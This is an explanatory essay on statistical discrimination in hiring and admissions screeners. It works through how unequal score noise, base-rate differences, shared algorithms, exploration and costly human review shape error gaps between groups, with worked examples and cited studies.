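An AI screener can behave like the best-estimate rule even if it isn't given the reliability of each group's scores. A model trained to predict job performance learns how much weight to give each part of a file, and it will give little weight to foreign transcripts if they predicted little in the past. *Fairness in Ranking under Disparate Uncertainty* (2023) shows that even a statistically optimal procedure gives middling probabilities to members of a group with few past records, and probabilities closer to 0 or 1 to members of the larger group. The company can check which rule its screener resembles by comparing how widely its scores spread in each group. If quality varies equally in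 both groups, raw scores spread more widely in the noisier group (1.41 against 1.12 here), whereas estimates spread less widely (0.71 against 0.89).

Some evidence from human recruiters fits the best-estimate rule. For *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs*, Braun, Bushnell and colleagues (2026) sent 36,880 applications from fictitious new graduates to 9,220 American job advertisements in 2016 and 2017. For management jobs, Black men, Black women, white women and Hispanic men got 18–28% fewer callbacks than white men with equivalent résumés. In the paper's model, recruiters' subjective impressions are noisier for these groups, while tests and certificates are equally precise for everyone. Two randomly assigned credentials narrowed the callback gap by about four percentage points, but only in jobs where recruiters could rely on structured criteria. Prejudice could produce a similar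 pattern, because it can also affect decisions more when recruiters rely on their own judgement.

### Why the two rules favour opposite groups

The reversal in the example is a general result. *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (Emelianov, Gast and colleagues, 2020) compares a "group-oblivious" selector, who ranks people by raw score, with a "Bayesian-optimal" selector, who ranks them by the best estimate of their quality. The comparison assumes that quality has the same normal distribution in both groups and that scores are unbiased. If the selector accepts fewer than half of all applicants, ranking by raw score under-represents the well-measured group, and ranking by best estimate under-represents the noisily measured one.

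When places are scarce, only the top of the range matters. The group with noisier signals has more very high scores but fewer very high estimates.

When the selector accepts more than half of the applicants, both effects reverse, because the cut-off is then below the average and the noisier group has more very low scores but fewer very low estimates. If the company accepted everyone with a raw score above −1.5, it would take 91.0% of group A and 85.6% of group B. If it accepted everyone with an estimate above −1, it would take 86.8% of group A and 92.1% of group B. When the selector accepts exactly half of the applicants, the cut-off is at the average, and each rule accepts half of each group.

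Lu and Smits (2026), in *Decision Noise in Threshold Selection*, describe the same effect for a fixed cut-off on the raw score. As noise grows, the selection rate moves towards 50%, whether it started above or below. They also show that the average quality of accepted applicants is a poor guide to how well the screener works. With the lenient raw cut-off of −1.5, accepted applicants have an average quality of 0.19 in group B and 0.16 in group A, even though the screener makes worse mistakes in group B. The average is higher in group B because the screener wrongly rejects many applicants there of slightly below-average quality. When noise is independent of quality and both are normal, noise can raise the average in this way only if a noise-free screener would accept more than about 80% of applicants.

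The switch at a 50% selection rate depends on the groups being alike in everything except noise. A longer version of the first paper, *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit and Differential Variance* by Emelianov, Gast and colleagues, also allows the groups to differ in average quality and in bias. Each rule still has a selection rate at which the favoured group changes, but that rate may not be 50% and may differ between the two rules. For example, if group B's raw scores are too low on average, this bias can cancel the advantage that noise gives the group when places are scarce.

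The models also take each person's quality and score as given, whereas real applicants respond to the screener. *Pitfall of Precision in Noisy Signaling* (2026) studies applicants who can pay to improve their signals. Once signals are precise enough, further precision raises the approval rate, so a group with less informative signals is approved less often. But a screener with only one application slot to offer would rather invite someone from that group, so the group's disadvantage at the screening stage need not extend to the whole process.

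### When equal selection rates raise quality

Emelianov and colleagues prove that when a company ranks people by raw score, requiring it to select both groups at the same rate raises the average quality of the people selected, although such requirements are usually expected to lower it. The result holds at any overall selection rate other than one half, assuming equal ability, unbiased scores and normal distributions. Under the same assumptions, the four-fifths rule, a looser American guideline under which one group's selection rate must be at least 80% of the other's, never lowers average quality.

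In the proof, average quality is a function of the share of places that go to the noisier group. It peaks once, at the share that the best-estimate rule would choose. When places are scarce, ranking by raw score gives the noisier group more than that share, and equal rates give it a share between the two. Moving from raw-score ranking to equal rates therefore raises average quality.

In the example, suppose the groups are the same size. A raw cut-off of 1.5 accepts 11.7% of all applicants, and those accepted have an average quality of 1.31. To accept 11.7% of each group instead, the company would lower the cut-off to 1.33 for group A and raise it to 1.68 for group B, which would raise the average quality of those accepted to 1.34. Filling the same number of places by ranking applicants on the best estimate of their quality would raise the average to 1.36. This would accept 14.4% of group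 A and 9.0% of group B, whereas the raw cut-off accepts 9.0% of group A and 14.4% of group B.

A selection-rate rule therefore takes places away from group B if the company had been ranking by raw score, and gives it places if the company had been ranking by best estimate. In the second case the company loses some quality, but Emelianov and colleagues show that the loss is limited. With these reliabilities, equal-sized groups and a selection rate of up to one half, average quality under the best-estimate rule is at most 12% higher than under equal rates. The actual difference is 1%.

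A further test of the result used the 2009 entrance exam grades of 384,977 applicants to India's institutes of technology. The grades stood for true quality, and artificial noise was added to them, with a standard deviation of 10 for men and between 10 and 100 for women. When women's scores were much noisier and places were scarce, selecting men and women at equal rates raised the average grade of those selected by up to about 20%. When the noise was the same for both, equal rates lowered it by around 2%, because more men had very high grades. The test shows that the result can hold when grades are not normally distributed. It is not evidence that entrance exams measure women less well, because the unequal noise was an assumption.

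Bias can also reverse the result. Suppose places are scarce and group B's raw scores are too low as well as noisy. The bias may push group B's selection rate below group A's, which is also where the best-estimate rule would put it. Equalising the rates could then raise group B's rate too far and reduce quality. The company would do better to correct the bias first.

In the 2020 paper, Emelianov and colleagues consider a two-stage process in which a selector makes a shortlist from noisy scores, learns the true quality of everyone on it and then picks the best. The selector cannot pick anyone left off the shortlist, however good they are. Shortlisting groups at equal rates still raises final quality if the shortlist is only slightly longer than the number of places, or if it includes more than half of the applicants. At lengths in between, it can lower quality, though by no more than 2% in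 the simulations. It can also make the final selection less equal than an unconstrained shortlist would.

Equal selection rates do not produce equal errors at any stage. When 11.7% of each group is accepted, someone of quality 1.5 has a 63% chance of passing in group A and a 43% chance in group B. The average quality of the people accepted is 1.50 in group A and 1.19 in group B. Lu and Smits prove that when two groups differ only in the scale of their noise and have equal selection rates, the share of accepted people who meet any given standard is never higher in the noisier group.

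Garg, Li and Monachou (2020), in *Dropping Standardized Testing for Admissions Trades Off Information and Access*, compare the admission chances of equally skilled students from different groups. They similarly conclude that a college can correct for bias but generally not for unequal variance.

### When the groups' averages differ

So far the gap has come from unequal noise. *Resolving the Disparate Impact of Uncertainty* (Reich, 2021) shows that a gap can also arise when the screener assesses both groups equally well, if one group has a lower share of qualified people. Uncertainty about who is qualified then leads the screener to reject a larger share of that group's qualified members.

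Suppose 700 people apply from each of two groups. In both groups, 80% of the screener's acceptances and 90% of its rejections are correct.

| | Higher-average group | Lower-average group |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 280 | 140 |
| Accepted | 300 | 100 |
| Qualified and accepted | 240 | 80 |
| Qualified but rejected | 40 | 60 |
| False negative rate | 14% | 43% |
| False positive rate | 14% | 4% |

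An acceptance is equally likely to be correct in both groups, and so is a rejection. But a qualified applicant in the lower-average group is three times as likely to be rejected as one in the higher-average group. The lower-average group has a third of the qualified applicants but gets a quarter of the places.

Reich's Theorem 1 sets out what it takes to avoid this. If base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, the lower-average group can have a false negative rate as low as the other group's only if at least one of two conditions holds:

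- The group is over-represented among the people accepted, meaning that its share of acceptances is larger than its share of qualified applicants.
- The screener's decisions are more trustworthy for the group: its rejections are right more often than the other group's, and its acceptances are right at least as often.

The proof starts from the identity that the share of qualified people whom the screener accepts equals precision times the selection rate, divided by the base rate. If the lower-average group is not over-represented, its selection rate is no larger relative to its base rate than the other group's, so it can match the other group's share only with higher precision. A parallel calculation shows that the lower-average group's rejections must also be correct more often.

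Matching the false positive rates as well requires over-representing the lower-average group, however trustworthy the decisions are. In the example, the screener would have to accept 120 qualified and 80 unqualified people from that group. The group would then have 40% of the places, and precision would be 60%, against 80% in the other group. The textbook *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a similar example with base rates of 50% and 30%. At every threshold applied to both groups on a calibrated score, the group with the higher base rate has more false positives and fewer false negatives.

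The theorem's conditions are necessary but not sufficient. A group can be over-represented and still have more false negatives if the screener accepts the wrong members of it. The theorem also requires unequal base rates. In the company's example, 20% of applicants in each group are qualified, so the theorem cannot explain the company's 20-point gap.

Reich explains the mechanism using Aigner and Cain's description of how scores shrink towards group averages. In Reich's example, reliability is 0.5 in both groups, and average ability is 0 in one and −1 in the other. People with an ability of 1 have an expected score of 0.5 in the higher-average group and 0 in the lower-average group. This gap equals the difference in averages multiplied by one minus the reliability, so it disappears only if the averages are equal or the score is perfectly reliable.

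A selective principal's high cut-off produces a much larger gap between the groups than a lenient principal's low one, even with the same scores. With a cut-off of 1, these equally able people have a 24% chance of passing in the higher-average group and an 8% chance in the other. With a cut-off of −1, their chances are 98% and 92%.

*An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (Elzayn and Goldin, 2026) gives a formula for the combined size of such gaps when scores are calibrated across the whole population and outcomes are yes-or-no. It adds up the gaps between groups in calibration and the gaps between their average scores among people with the same outcome, weighting each gap by how many people it involves and how far the groups overlap there. The total equals the score's mean squared error multiplied by the difference between one group's share of the people with the outcome and its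 share of the people without it. A more accurate score therefore has a smaller total, and an adjustment that closes one gap by making the score less accurate widens the others by more than it narrows the first.

When base rates are equal, the formula gives a total of zero even if the groups fare differently, because it subtracts one error gap from the other. In the company's case, group B has 40 more false negatives and 40 more false positives than group A, so the two gaps cancel. The formula measures the unfairness that unequal base rates make unavoidable, but it can miss a gap caused by unequal noise.

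### Why hiding group membership does not remove the gap

A company might try to avoid these problems by keeping group membership out of the data. Reich tested this idea on the Survey of Income and Program Participation, a large household survey by the US Census Bureau. The score predicted whether people would report being able to pay their rent, mortgage and utility bills in 2016, using only their total assets, total debt and monthly income from two years earlier. Reich compared two groups by education, which the score did not use. Of the people who had studied beyond high school, 93% reported being able to pay, compared with 89% of those who had not.

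At every cut-off, the score approved less-educated people less often, both among those who went on to pay and among those who did not. Less-educated people who would pay were therefore more likely to be refused than more-educated people who would pay, although the score contained no information about schooling.

The illustration simulates lending, using self-reported bill payments in place of loans. Its score was also very weak. The mean squared error for less-educated people was 0.098, about what a lender would get by giving each of them an 89% chance of paying. The direction of the gap supports the theory, but we can learn little about commercial credit scores from its size.

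Hiding education made no difference in principle because assets, debt and income already accounted for the difference between the groups. Reich assumes that the permitted data fully explain why one group has a lower average. Two people with the same score then have the same expected ability whatever their group, so a lender who learned their group would change neither the estimate nor the cut-off. The error gap arises because the data leave out information about each person. They don't distinguish qualified people with few assets, who are more common in the lower-average group, from other people with few assets. Removing more variables would make the score less certain and could widen the gap, so Reich recommends collecting more data about the lower-average group instead.

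Hiding group membership changes the estimates if the permitted data do not fully explain the difference in averages, or if the groups have equal averages but unequal noise, as in the example at the start of this section. With groups of equal size, a company that could not see group membership but wanted an expected quality above 1 would set one raw cut-off of about 1.56 for everyone. That is close to the raw-score rule, so hiding the groups would raise group B's selection rate and lower its false negative rate. It would do this without giving the company any new information about individuals, by accepting more unqualified people from group B and rejecting more qualified people from group A.

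Liang, Lu and Mu (2022), in *Algorithm Design*, work out when a ban on using group membership harms every designer who cares about accuracy and fairness, however they weigh the two. They define accuracy as low error rates in both groups and fairness as a small difference between those rates. The ban harms all such designers if the other inputs are "group-balanced", meaning that each group's best rule makes fewer errors in that group than in the other. Otherwise, some designers lose nothing.

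Inputs that measure one group more accurately can easily fail this test, as the scores in the example do. The best raw cut-off for group B is 2, but even that gives the wrong decision for more of group B (13.3%) than of group A (12.4%). Someone who cared mainly about a small difference in error rates might accept that cut-off for everybody, and would not need to know who belonged to which group. But compared with giving each group its own best cut-off, the difference would narrow only because wrong decisions in group A would rise from 8.6% to 12.4%, while group B's error rate would stay the same.

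## Checking the economic model against a deployed classifier

The predictions so far come from a model of an employer. The model assumes that pay adjusts to expected quality, that the decision-maker knows how noisy each group's scores are, and that the noise averages zero. It also assumes that employers make mistakes independently of one another, that applicants' signals stay the same, and that the market learns from experience. A deployed classifier can break any of these assumptions. Some violations widen the error gap and others shrink or reverse it, so the company should check each assumption before relying on the predictions.

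### Pay that adjusts to expected quality

Noise alone leaves equally able groups with equal average pay in Phelps's model, but a yes-or-no decision has no such adjustment.

Aigner and Cain looked for a reason why average pay might still differ, and found one in employers' dislike of risk. An employer who dislikes risk values a worker at

expected quality − k × variance that remains once the score is known

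where *k* measures how strong the dislike is. In the first worked example, the remaining variance was 20 in group A and 60 in group B. If *k* is 0.1, the employer takes 2 points off everyone in group A and 6 points off everyone in group B. Average pay then falls from 50 to 48 in group A and to 44 in group B.

Aigner and Cain doubted that the discount would be large in practice. Big firms can spread the risk over many workers, and employers who mind risk less would bid up group B's wages. A large discount would also give someone a reason to develop a better test for group B.

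The model assumes that the terms offered to an applicant, such as a wage or an interest rate, adjust with the score. A company can check this by looking at what changes as the score changes. A lender that gradually raises the interest rate as scores fall is fairly close to the model. If the score only decides who gets in, the cut-off predictions apply. This is the case for a company with a fixed salary and a pass mark, which cannot offer a doubtful applicant a lower wage for a trial period and raise it later.

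### Knowing how noisy each group's scores are

An employer in the model discounts group B's scores more heavily because it knows they are noisier. A classifier trained on pooled data does this only if something in the file, such as a foreign transcript, indicates that the score is noisier. If its only input is a grade average, it treats everyone with the same average alike.

In the example with reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, a separate discount for each group gave false negative rates of 36% in group A and 67% in group B. A model trained on equal numbers from both groups, and given no information that distinguishes them, would use a single raw cut-off of about 1.56. Its false negative rates would be 55% in group A and 52% in group B, so group A's rate would now be slightly higher. Its false positive rates would be 1% in group A and 7% in group B.

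If group A supplies 90% of the training records, the cut-off falls to about 1.30, close to the best cut-off for group A. The false negative rates are then 39% for group A and 42% for group B, and the false positive rates are 3% and 10%, respectively.

The company can test whether the deployed model fully discounts for noise by training a second version that includes group membership as an input and is not used for decisions. If the second version gives high-scoring group B applicants lower predictions than the deployed model does, the deployed model was not fully discounting for noise.

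Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020), in *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms*, argue that a planner who wants fairer outcomes should still give the predictor every characteristic, including group membership. The planner should pursue fairness afterwards, by giving more weight to the disadvantaged group's outcomes when deciding whom to admit. Discarding information only makes the predictions worse. In the example, though, a company that improved its predictions without adding this weight would change the gap from −3 points to 31. The argument also assumes that the planner runs the screener. For private firms, some of which may want to discriminate, Rambachan and colleagues would allow any predictive characteristic only if a regulator can inspect the data, the training procedure and the decision rule.

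### Noise that averages zero

The predictions for a noisy group can fail if its scores are also biased. Suppose the company accepts everyone with a raw score above 1.5, but group B's scores are half a point too low as well as noisy. This is equivalent to applying a cut-off of 2 to unbiased scores. Group B's selection rate falls from 14.4% to 7.9%, below group A's 9.0%, and its false negative rate rises from 50% to 67%. Scores that are half a point too high would instead raise group B's selection rate and lower its false negative rate.

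Bias can also come from the choice of outcome. Rambachan and colleagues cite a health-care tool that produced large racial disparities because its designers trained it to predict the cost of a patient's care instead of the patient's health. They think biased data can still be useful. A supervisor's unfair ratings may contain some information about who works well, and the company can use that information if it allows for the bias in its decisions.

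More precise scores can make a bias more harmful. Khan (2023), in *Can Unbiased Predictive AI Amplify Bias?*, models loan officers who see an unbiased prediction of default risk, add a fixed penalty for minority applicants and refuse the loan if the total is above a cut-off. Suppose the cut-off is 0.5, the penalty is 0.1 and an applicant's true risk is 0.45. If the prediction's noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the officers refuse 69% of minority applicants at this risk and 31% of the others. If a better algorithm cuts the standard deviation to 0.02, they refuse 99% and 1%, because errors are now rarely large enough to bring a minority applicant below the cut-off or push another applicant above it.

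For applicants with a true risk of 0.3, the better algorithm cuts refusals from 16% of minority applicants and 2% of others to almost none in either group, so the gap almost disappears. The overall gap can therefore rise or fall, depending on how many applicants are close to the cut-off. Khan assumes that the officers keep the same penalty under the new algorithm, which is more plausible in the short run. The arithmetic is the same if the penalty is in the screener's own score, so the company should correct a bias before it pays for more precision.

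### Employers who make separate mistakes

Aigner and Cain doubted that mistaken beliefs could sustain discrimination. An employer who undervalued a group would lose good workers to rivals, unless every current and potential employer made the same mistake. That exception matters more when many employers use the same screener, a situation researchers call algorithmic monoculture.

Suppose five companies each reject 20% of qualified applicants in group A and 40% in group B. If their errors are independent, a qualified person who applies to all five has about a 0.03% chance of being rejected by all of them in group A and about a 1% chance in group B. If all five use the same screener and pass mark, those chances are 20% and 40%. The error gap at each company is 20 percentage points in both cases, but the gap in the chance of being rejected by all five grows from about 1 percentage point to 20.

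Kleinberg and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) proves that a shared algorithm can lower the overall quality of employers' decisions even if it is more accurate for any one employer alone. When errors are independent, one employer can hire a good applicant whom another has missed.

The largest field evidence comes from *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), which uses data on 4.2 million applications to 156 employers, all screened by one vendor, pymetrics, between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games, and pymetrics scored them with models trained on how each client's current employees had played. On average, the models rejected 41.8% of applicants. Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% were rejected from all four, compared with about 3% if the decisions had been independent at the average rejection rate.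 Of those who applied to ten positions, 4% were rejected from all ten.

Bommasani and colleagues compare this with an experiment that sent 83,000 fictitious résumés to 108 large American companies, where complete rejection was about as common as independent decisions would predict. The experimenters had made the résumés about equally appealing, which weakens the comparison because employers had few differences in quality to agree about. Real applicants do differ in quality, so some of the repeated rejections at pymetrics may have been correct.

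The study's results on race do not depend on that comparison. With all positions pooled, Black applicants' selection rate was 90% of white applicants', which passes the four-fifths rule. When Bommasani and colleagues looked at each position separately, about 11% of positions failed the rule for Black applicants, and those positions received 26% of Black applicants' applications. These are gaps in selection rates, and it is not possible to tell from the data how many rejected applicants were qualified.

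Employers can make similar mistakes even if they buy different models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) simulated 20 firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants. If the firms ranked people independently, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, around 20% got none.

In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) tried to separate shared bias from shared good judgement. They had ten open models choose between two candidates for jobs in 76 occupations, varying the name and graduation date of one candidate to suggest race, gender and age. They tested each model before and after post-training, the stage that teaches a model to follow instructions. They counted a candidate as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose the other candidate more than half the time. Post-training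 raised the exclusion rate from 5.6% to 17.3%. Most of the increase came from models agreeing more about skills and experience, but age bias also grew in eight of the ten models. After post-training, the models excluded 20.1% of older candidates and 14.5% of younger ones.

The harm depends on how employers use the scores. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) describes firms that share a ranking and take turns to hire the best candidate still available. Rejection by one firm doesn't mean rejection by all, because the next firm chooses from a smaller pool. If ten firms have one place each and 100 people apply, 90 people miss out whether or not the firms share a ranking. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts a limit on the total loss in a hiring market with shared advice and finds no grave risk to overall welfare. But that limit doesn't show how much of the loss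 falls on group B, whose good applicants would all depend on the same poor signal.

The company can ask its vendor which other employers use the same model and pass mark. It can also run a sample of its files through several screeners and count how many qualified people from each group are rejected by every screener.

### Signals that stay the same

Patty and Penn note that research on algorithmic fairness usually treats applicants' traits as fixed, whereas in many economic models people can respond to how employers judge them. Aigner and Cain discuss a model by Michael Spence in which workers pay for a signal of their ability. The signal is useful because it costs able workers less.

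Suppose a tailored job application takes an able applicant 10 hours to write and a weak applicant 40, and a chance at the job is worth 20 hours of work. Only able applicants will write one, so the employer is right to treat it as a sign of ability. If a language model cuts the time to one hour for everybody, weak applicants will write them too, and the employer can no longer use a tailored application to judge ability.

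Now suppose able applicants in group B needed 30 hours because they were writing in a second language. Before language models, they did not send tailored applications, and the screener could not distinguish them from weak applicants. Language models remove that obstacle, but they also remove the information that applications used to give about group A.

The error gap can therefore shrink while the screener becomes less accurate. In the example with reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, suppose machine-written text adds noise with a variance of 0.75 to every score. Reliability falls to 0.5 in group A and 0.36 in group B. With a cut-off of 1 on the best estimate, the false negative rate rises from 36% to 67% in group A and from 67% to 81% in group B. The gap falls from 31 points to 14, but the screener rejects a larger share of qualified people in both groups.

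A screener that gives higher scores to machine-written text would add a bias in favour of whichever group uses AI writing tools more. The company can test for this by having a language model rewrite a sample of applications without changing the facts, then scoring both versions. It should also re-estimate each group's signal quality using recent applicants, since older records may describe a signal that no longer exists.

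Spence's model can also have an equilibrium in which equally able groups need different levels of the signal to get the same job. Aigner and Cain thought this would not last, because an able worker from the disadvantaged group could offer to work for less in return for a lower requirement, but applicants cannot make that offer to an automated cut-off.

### A market that learns

Decision-makers can learn from their mistakes only if they see them. A classifier that receives outcome data only for the people it accepts may collect almost no new data on group B. Its estimates for group B then stay uncertain and close to the average, and it keeps rejecting people in that group who would have done well.

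Che, Kim and Zhong (2019), in *Statistical Discrimination in Ratings-Guided Markets*, show that a similar trap can arise even if the groups are identical and the rating system treats them alike. In their model, sellers switch at random between being good and bad. Buyers see only a seller's group and a good or bad rating, and each sale gives a wrong rating a chance to be put right. Among sellers with a good rating, the share who really are good is

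1 − δ / (2δ + ψα)

where δ is the rate at which sellers switch, ψ is the rate at which they make sales and α is the chance that a sale corrects a wrong rating. Suppose sellers switch once every ten years on average and α is one half. If well-rated sellers in one group make a sale every year, 86% of them are good. If those in the other group make one every five years, only 67% are. Buyers therefore have a reason to prefer the first group, and their custom keeps its ratings more accurate.

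Onuchic describes a model by Bardhi, Guo and Strulovici in which early discrimination corrects itself if employers learn from good news about workers, but spirals if they learn from bad news.

An employer can escape the trap by accepting some people partly for what it will learn from them. Computer scientists call this exploration, as opposed to exploitation, which means choosing whoever looks best on current evidence. An interview with an unfamiliar kind of applicant may be less likely to produce a hire today, but the result improves later decisions.

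Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024), in *Hiring as Exploration*, tested this idea on 88,666 applications to a large American company for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. The company's recruiters rejected 95% of applicants based on their résumés alone, and only one interview in ten led to a hire. Li and colleagues trained two algorithms on interviews from 2016 and 2017. They then determined which of the 39,947 people who applied between January 2018 and April 2019 each algorithm would have selected for the same number of interviews.

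The first algorithm used ordinary supervised learning and chose the people with the highest predicted chance of being hired if interviewed. The second added a bonus for uncertainty:

score = predicted chance of being hired + 1.96 × uncertainty of the prediction

The uncertainty is larger for people whose characteristics are rare in the training data. An applicant with a 10% predicted chance and an uncertainty of 1 point scores about 12, while one with an 8% chance and an uncertainty of 3 points scores about 14 and gets the interview. Li and colleagues retrained both algorithms after every 100 applicants.

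| | Recruiters | Supervised learning | Exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black or Hispanic share of interviewees | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |
| Female share of interviewees | 34% | 41% | 38% |
| Share of interviewees hired | 10% | 32% (estimate) | 27% (estimate) |

The hiring figures for the algorithms are estimates because the company never interviewed many of the people the algorithms chose. Li and colleagues inferred the missing results from interviewed applicants with similar records. This works only if recruiters weren't using information that the data leave out. Li and colleagues could check this because the company had assigned applicants to recruiters at random. People chosen by strict recruiters did no better than people chosen by lenient ones, so there was little sign that recruiters could spot talent the data didn't show. Among applicants whom only a lenient recruiter would have interviewed,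 those with high exploration scores were more likely to be hired, and more likely to be Black or Hispanic.

Two alternatives did worse on at least one measure. When Li and colleagues hid race, ethnicity and gender from the exploration algorithm, the Black and Hispanic share fell from 24% to 14% and the hiring rate dropped slightly. When they gave the supervised algorithm a quota that matched the applicant pool, only about 10% of its choices would have been hired. They think this was because the quota applied to every batch of 100 applicants, however strong or weak the candidates were.

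A simulation steadily raised the quality of Black applicants until all of them would have been hired. The exploration algorithm detected the change much sooner than the supervised algorithm. When the simulation instead lowered a minority group's quality, the exploration algorithm selected far fewer of its members, so exploration does not guarantee that a group will keep being selected in the long run.

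The researchers never used the algorithms on live applicants, and they could retrain them only on people whom the recruiters had also interviewed. Neither algorithm visibly learned in the 16 months of real data. Success meant being hired, which depends on managers who may be biased, and only 296 of the nearly 49,000 applicants in the training period had job performance ratings. The study is good evidence that a company can interview more people from under-represented groups without wasting more interviews. It does not directly show a smaller gap in false negatives, because it did not measure how many qualified people each algorithm missed in each group.

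Interviews are a form of costly review, so exploration gives the company its own reason to interview group B applicants. That reason weakens as results accumulate and uncertainty falls, and it exists only if the company feeds the results back into the screener. The company can check whether this is happening by counting how many group B outcomes enter the training data at each update.

### How each failure changes the gap

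The table shows how each failure affects group B's disadvantage in false negatives when places are scarce.

| What happens in practice | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|
| A pass mark on the best estimate replaces adjustable pay | Enlarges it |
| A pooled model cannot discount for group B's noise | Shrinks or reverses it, but widens the false positive gap |
| Group B's scores are too low | Enlarges it |
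| Group B's scores are too high | Shrinks or reverses it |
| Employers share a screener | Leaves it unchanged at each employer, but enlarges the gap in rejection everywhere |
| Language models make all applications less informative | Can shrink it, by adding errors in both groups |
| The screener favours machine-written text | Enlarges it if group A uses the tools more, and shrinks or reverses it if group B does |
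| The screener learns only from people it accepts | Keeps it in place or enlarges it |

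## Predicting whom the principal will choose to review

A company may know that its screener is less accurate for group B and still review only applicants from group A. If every file takes the same effort to review, the reviewer does better with files that show clearly who is good. Fish, Sen and Ziani (February 2025) study this problem in PhD admissions, where a university committee makes the first offers and professors can then look for more students themselves. They prove that a professor who chooses freely between two groups reviews nobody from the group with noisier applications.

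### A free screener and a costly second look

In the model, a student's quality *t* is a mix of ability *s* and fit *f*, which is how well the student suits a particular professor's research:

t = α × f + (1 − α) × s

Alpha (α), which runs from 0 to 1, is the weight the professor puts on fit. The committee sees only a noisy test score for ability and admits everyone above a pass mark. It corresponds to the AI screener because its screening costs the professor nothing. The committee and the professor want the same students when α is 0, but at 1 the professor cares only about fit, and the committee's choices are no better for the professor than random ones.

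The professor can fill any remaining places by opening more applications, at a cost of *c* each. An opened application gives a noisy reading of both fit and ability, and the professor accepts everyone whose overall reading is above a threshold. A higher threshold brings in better students but means opening more files for each one accepted. The net value of a filled place is therefore

v = average quality of people accepted − c / share of reviewed people accepted

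If a review costs 0.1 and one reviewed applicant in five passes, each filled place costs 0.5 in reviewing.

The best threshold follows from a stopping rule. Suppose the professor has just opened a file and estimated the applicant's quality. Accepting this person uses up a place that would otherwise be worth *v*, so the professor should accept only if the estimate is above *v*. Opening one more file is worth the cost as long as the expected gain over *v* is at least *c*. With average quality set at 0 and normal distributions, the two conditions together give

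σ × [φ(v/σ) − (v/σ) × (1 − Φ(v/σ))] = c

Here σ is the standard deviation of the best estimates, φ is the height of the standard normal curve at a given point, and Φ is the share of the area under the curve to the left of that point. The left side is the average amount by which a new estimate exceeds *v*, counting the excess as zero when the estimate is below *v*. Fish, Sen and Ziani write the condition in terms of the raw reading, which gives the same answer. The equation has one solution, which a computer can find quickly by trial and error.

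Noisier readings pull the best estimates closer to the average, which makes σ smaller. Each review is then less valuable, because a professor gains from review by finding people far above the average. If the review cost *c* is more than about 0.4 times σ, the professor does better to leave the remaining places empty. Below that limit, a higher cost makes the professor open fewer files, set a lower threshold and end up with weaker students.

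### Why every place goes to group A

Fish, Sen and Ziani then divide applicants into two groups with the same distribution of fit and ability. Applications from group B are harder to read, for example because the professor has little experience with their universities. The hiring company is in a similar position, since its staff may find foreign transcripts as hard to interpret as the screener does.

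As in the cut-off example, suppose quality has a variance of 1 and the noise has a variance of 0.25 in group A and 1 in group B. Suppose also that each review costs 0.1. The table applies the paper's formulas to each group separately. The numbers here and in the later examples are illustrations calculated for these assumptions and do not appear in the paper.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
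| Standard deviation of best estimates | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| Lowest estimate accepted | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Lowest raw reading accepted | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Reviews per hire | 5.0 | 4.2 |
| Average quality of hires | 1.25 | 0.92 |
| Net value of a filled place | 0.75 | 0.50 |

If the principal has 20 places to fill and can use either group, each place moved from B to A gains about 0.25, so the principal does best by moving all 20. The theorem's proof uses the same reasoning. Total value is linear in the number of places given to each group, so its maximum lies at one end of the range.

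The principal would review only group A even if the difference in noise were tiny. If the noise variance in group B were 0.26 instead of 1, a place filled from B would be worth almost as much as one filled from A (0.747 compared with 0.752), but the principal would still not review anyone from B.

Lowering the cost of review equally for both groups strengthens the principal's preference for group A. Halving the cost to 0.05 raises the value of a place to 1.07 in group A and 0.77 in group B, so the difference grows from 0.25 to 0.31. If group A's reviews still cost 0.1, the cost of reviewing group B would have to fall to about 0.052 to make the principal indifferent between the groups.

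In Escudé and colleagues' interview model, only some firms ignore the noisier group, so the complete exclusion in the 2025 theorem depends on that theorem's particular assumptions.

The 2025 paper concludes that a central committee can be fairer than individual professors, because even a single pass mark for everyone admits some people from group B, though at a lower rate than group A. But the committee in the paper's model uses raw scores, and a raw cut-off favours the noisier group when places are scarce, as in the earlier cut-off example.

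The paper also examines how many places the committee should fill. To maximize average quality, the committee should always fill all of them or none, depending on which source supplies better students. That comparison leaves out the cost of review. Suppose the committee's students have an average quality of 0.9. Reviewed students from group A are better, at 1.25, but subtracting the cost of five reviews per student leaves the professor with only 0.75, so the professor would be better off with the committee's students.

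### How the prediction changes with the assumptions

The professor in the theorem never runs out of group A applicants, but the company might. Suppose each group has 1,000 applicants, the noise and costs are the same as above, and the company fills all 400 of its places through review. At five reviews per hire, it would need about 2,000 group A applicants to fill every place at the standard of 0.75, twice as many as it has.

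When group A is too small for that, the company first lowers its standard for group A. It opens files from group B only when there are fewer than about 3.5 group A applicants per place, because its standard for group A has by then fallen to 0.50, the value of a place filled from group B. With 2.5 group A applicants per place, the company reviews everyone in group A and accepts the 288 people whose estimates are above 0.50. It then opens about 465 files from group B to fill the other 112 places.

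This result is less extreme than the theorem's, but the error gap is still large. If "qualified" means having a quality above 1, the company misses 8% of qualified people in group A and 68% in group B, mainly because it leaves more than half of group B's files unopened. An automated rule that had the same evidence about all 2,000 people at no cost, and filled the 400 places by best estimate, would miss 14% and 44%. Making the evidence costly therefore doubles the gap from about 30 points to about 60, even though the reviewer is unprejudiced and judges every opened file correctly on the evidence in it.

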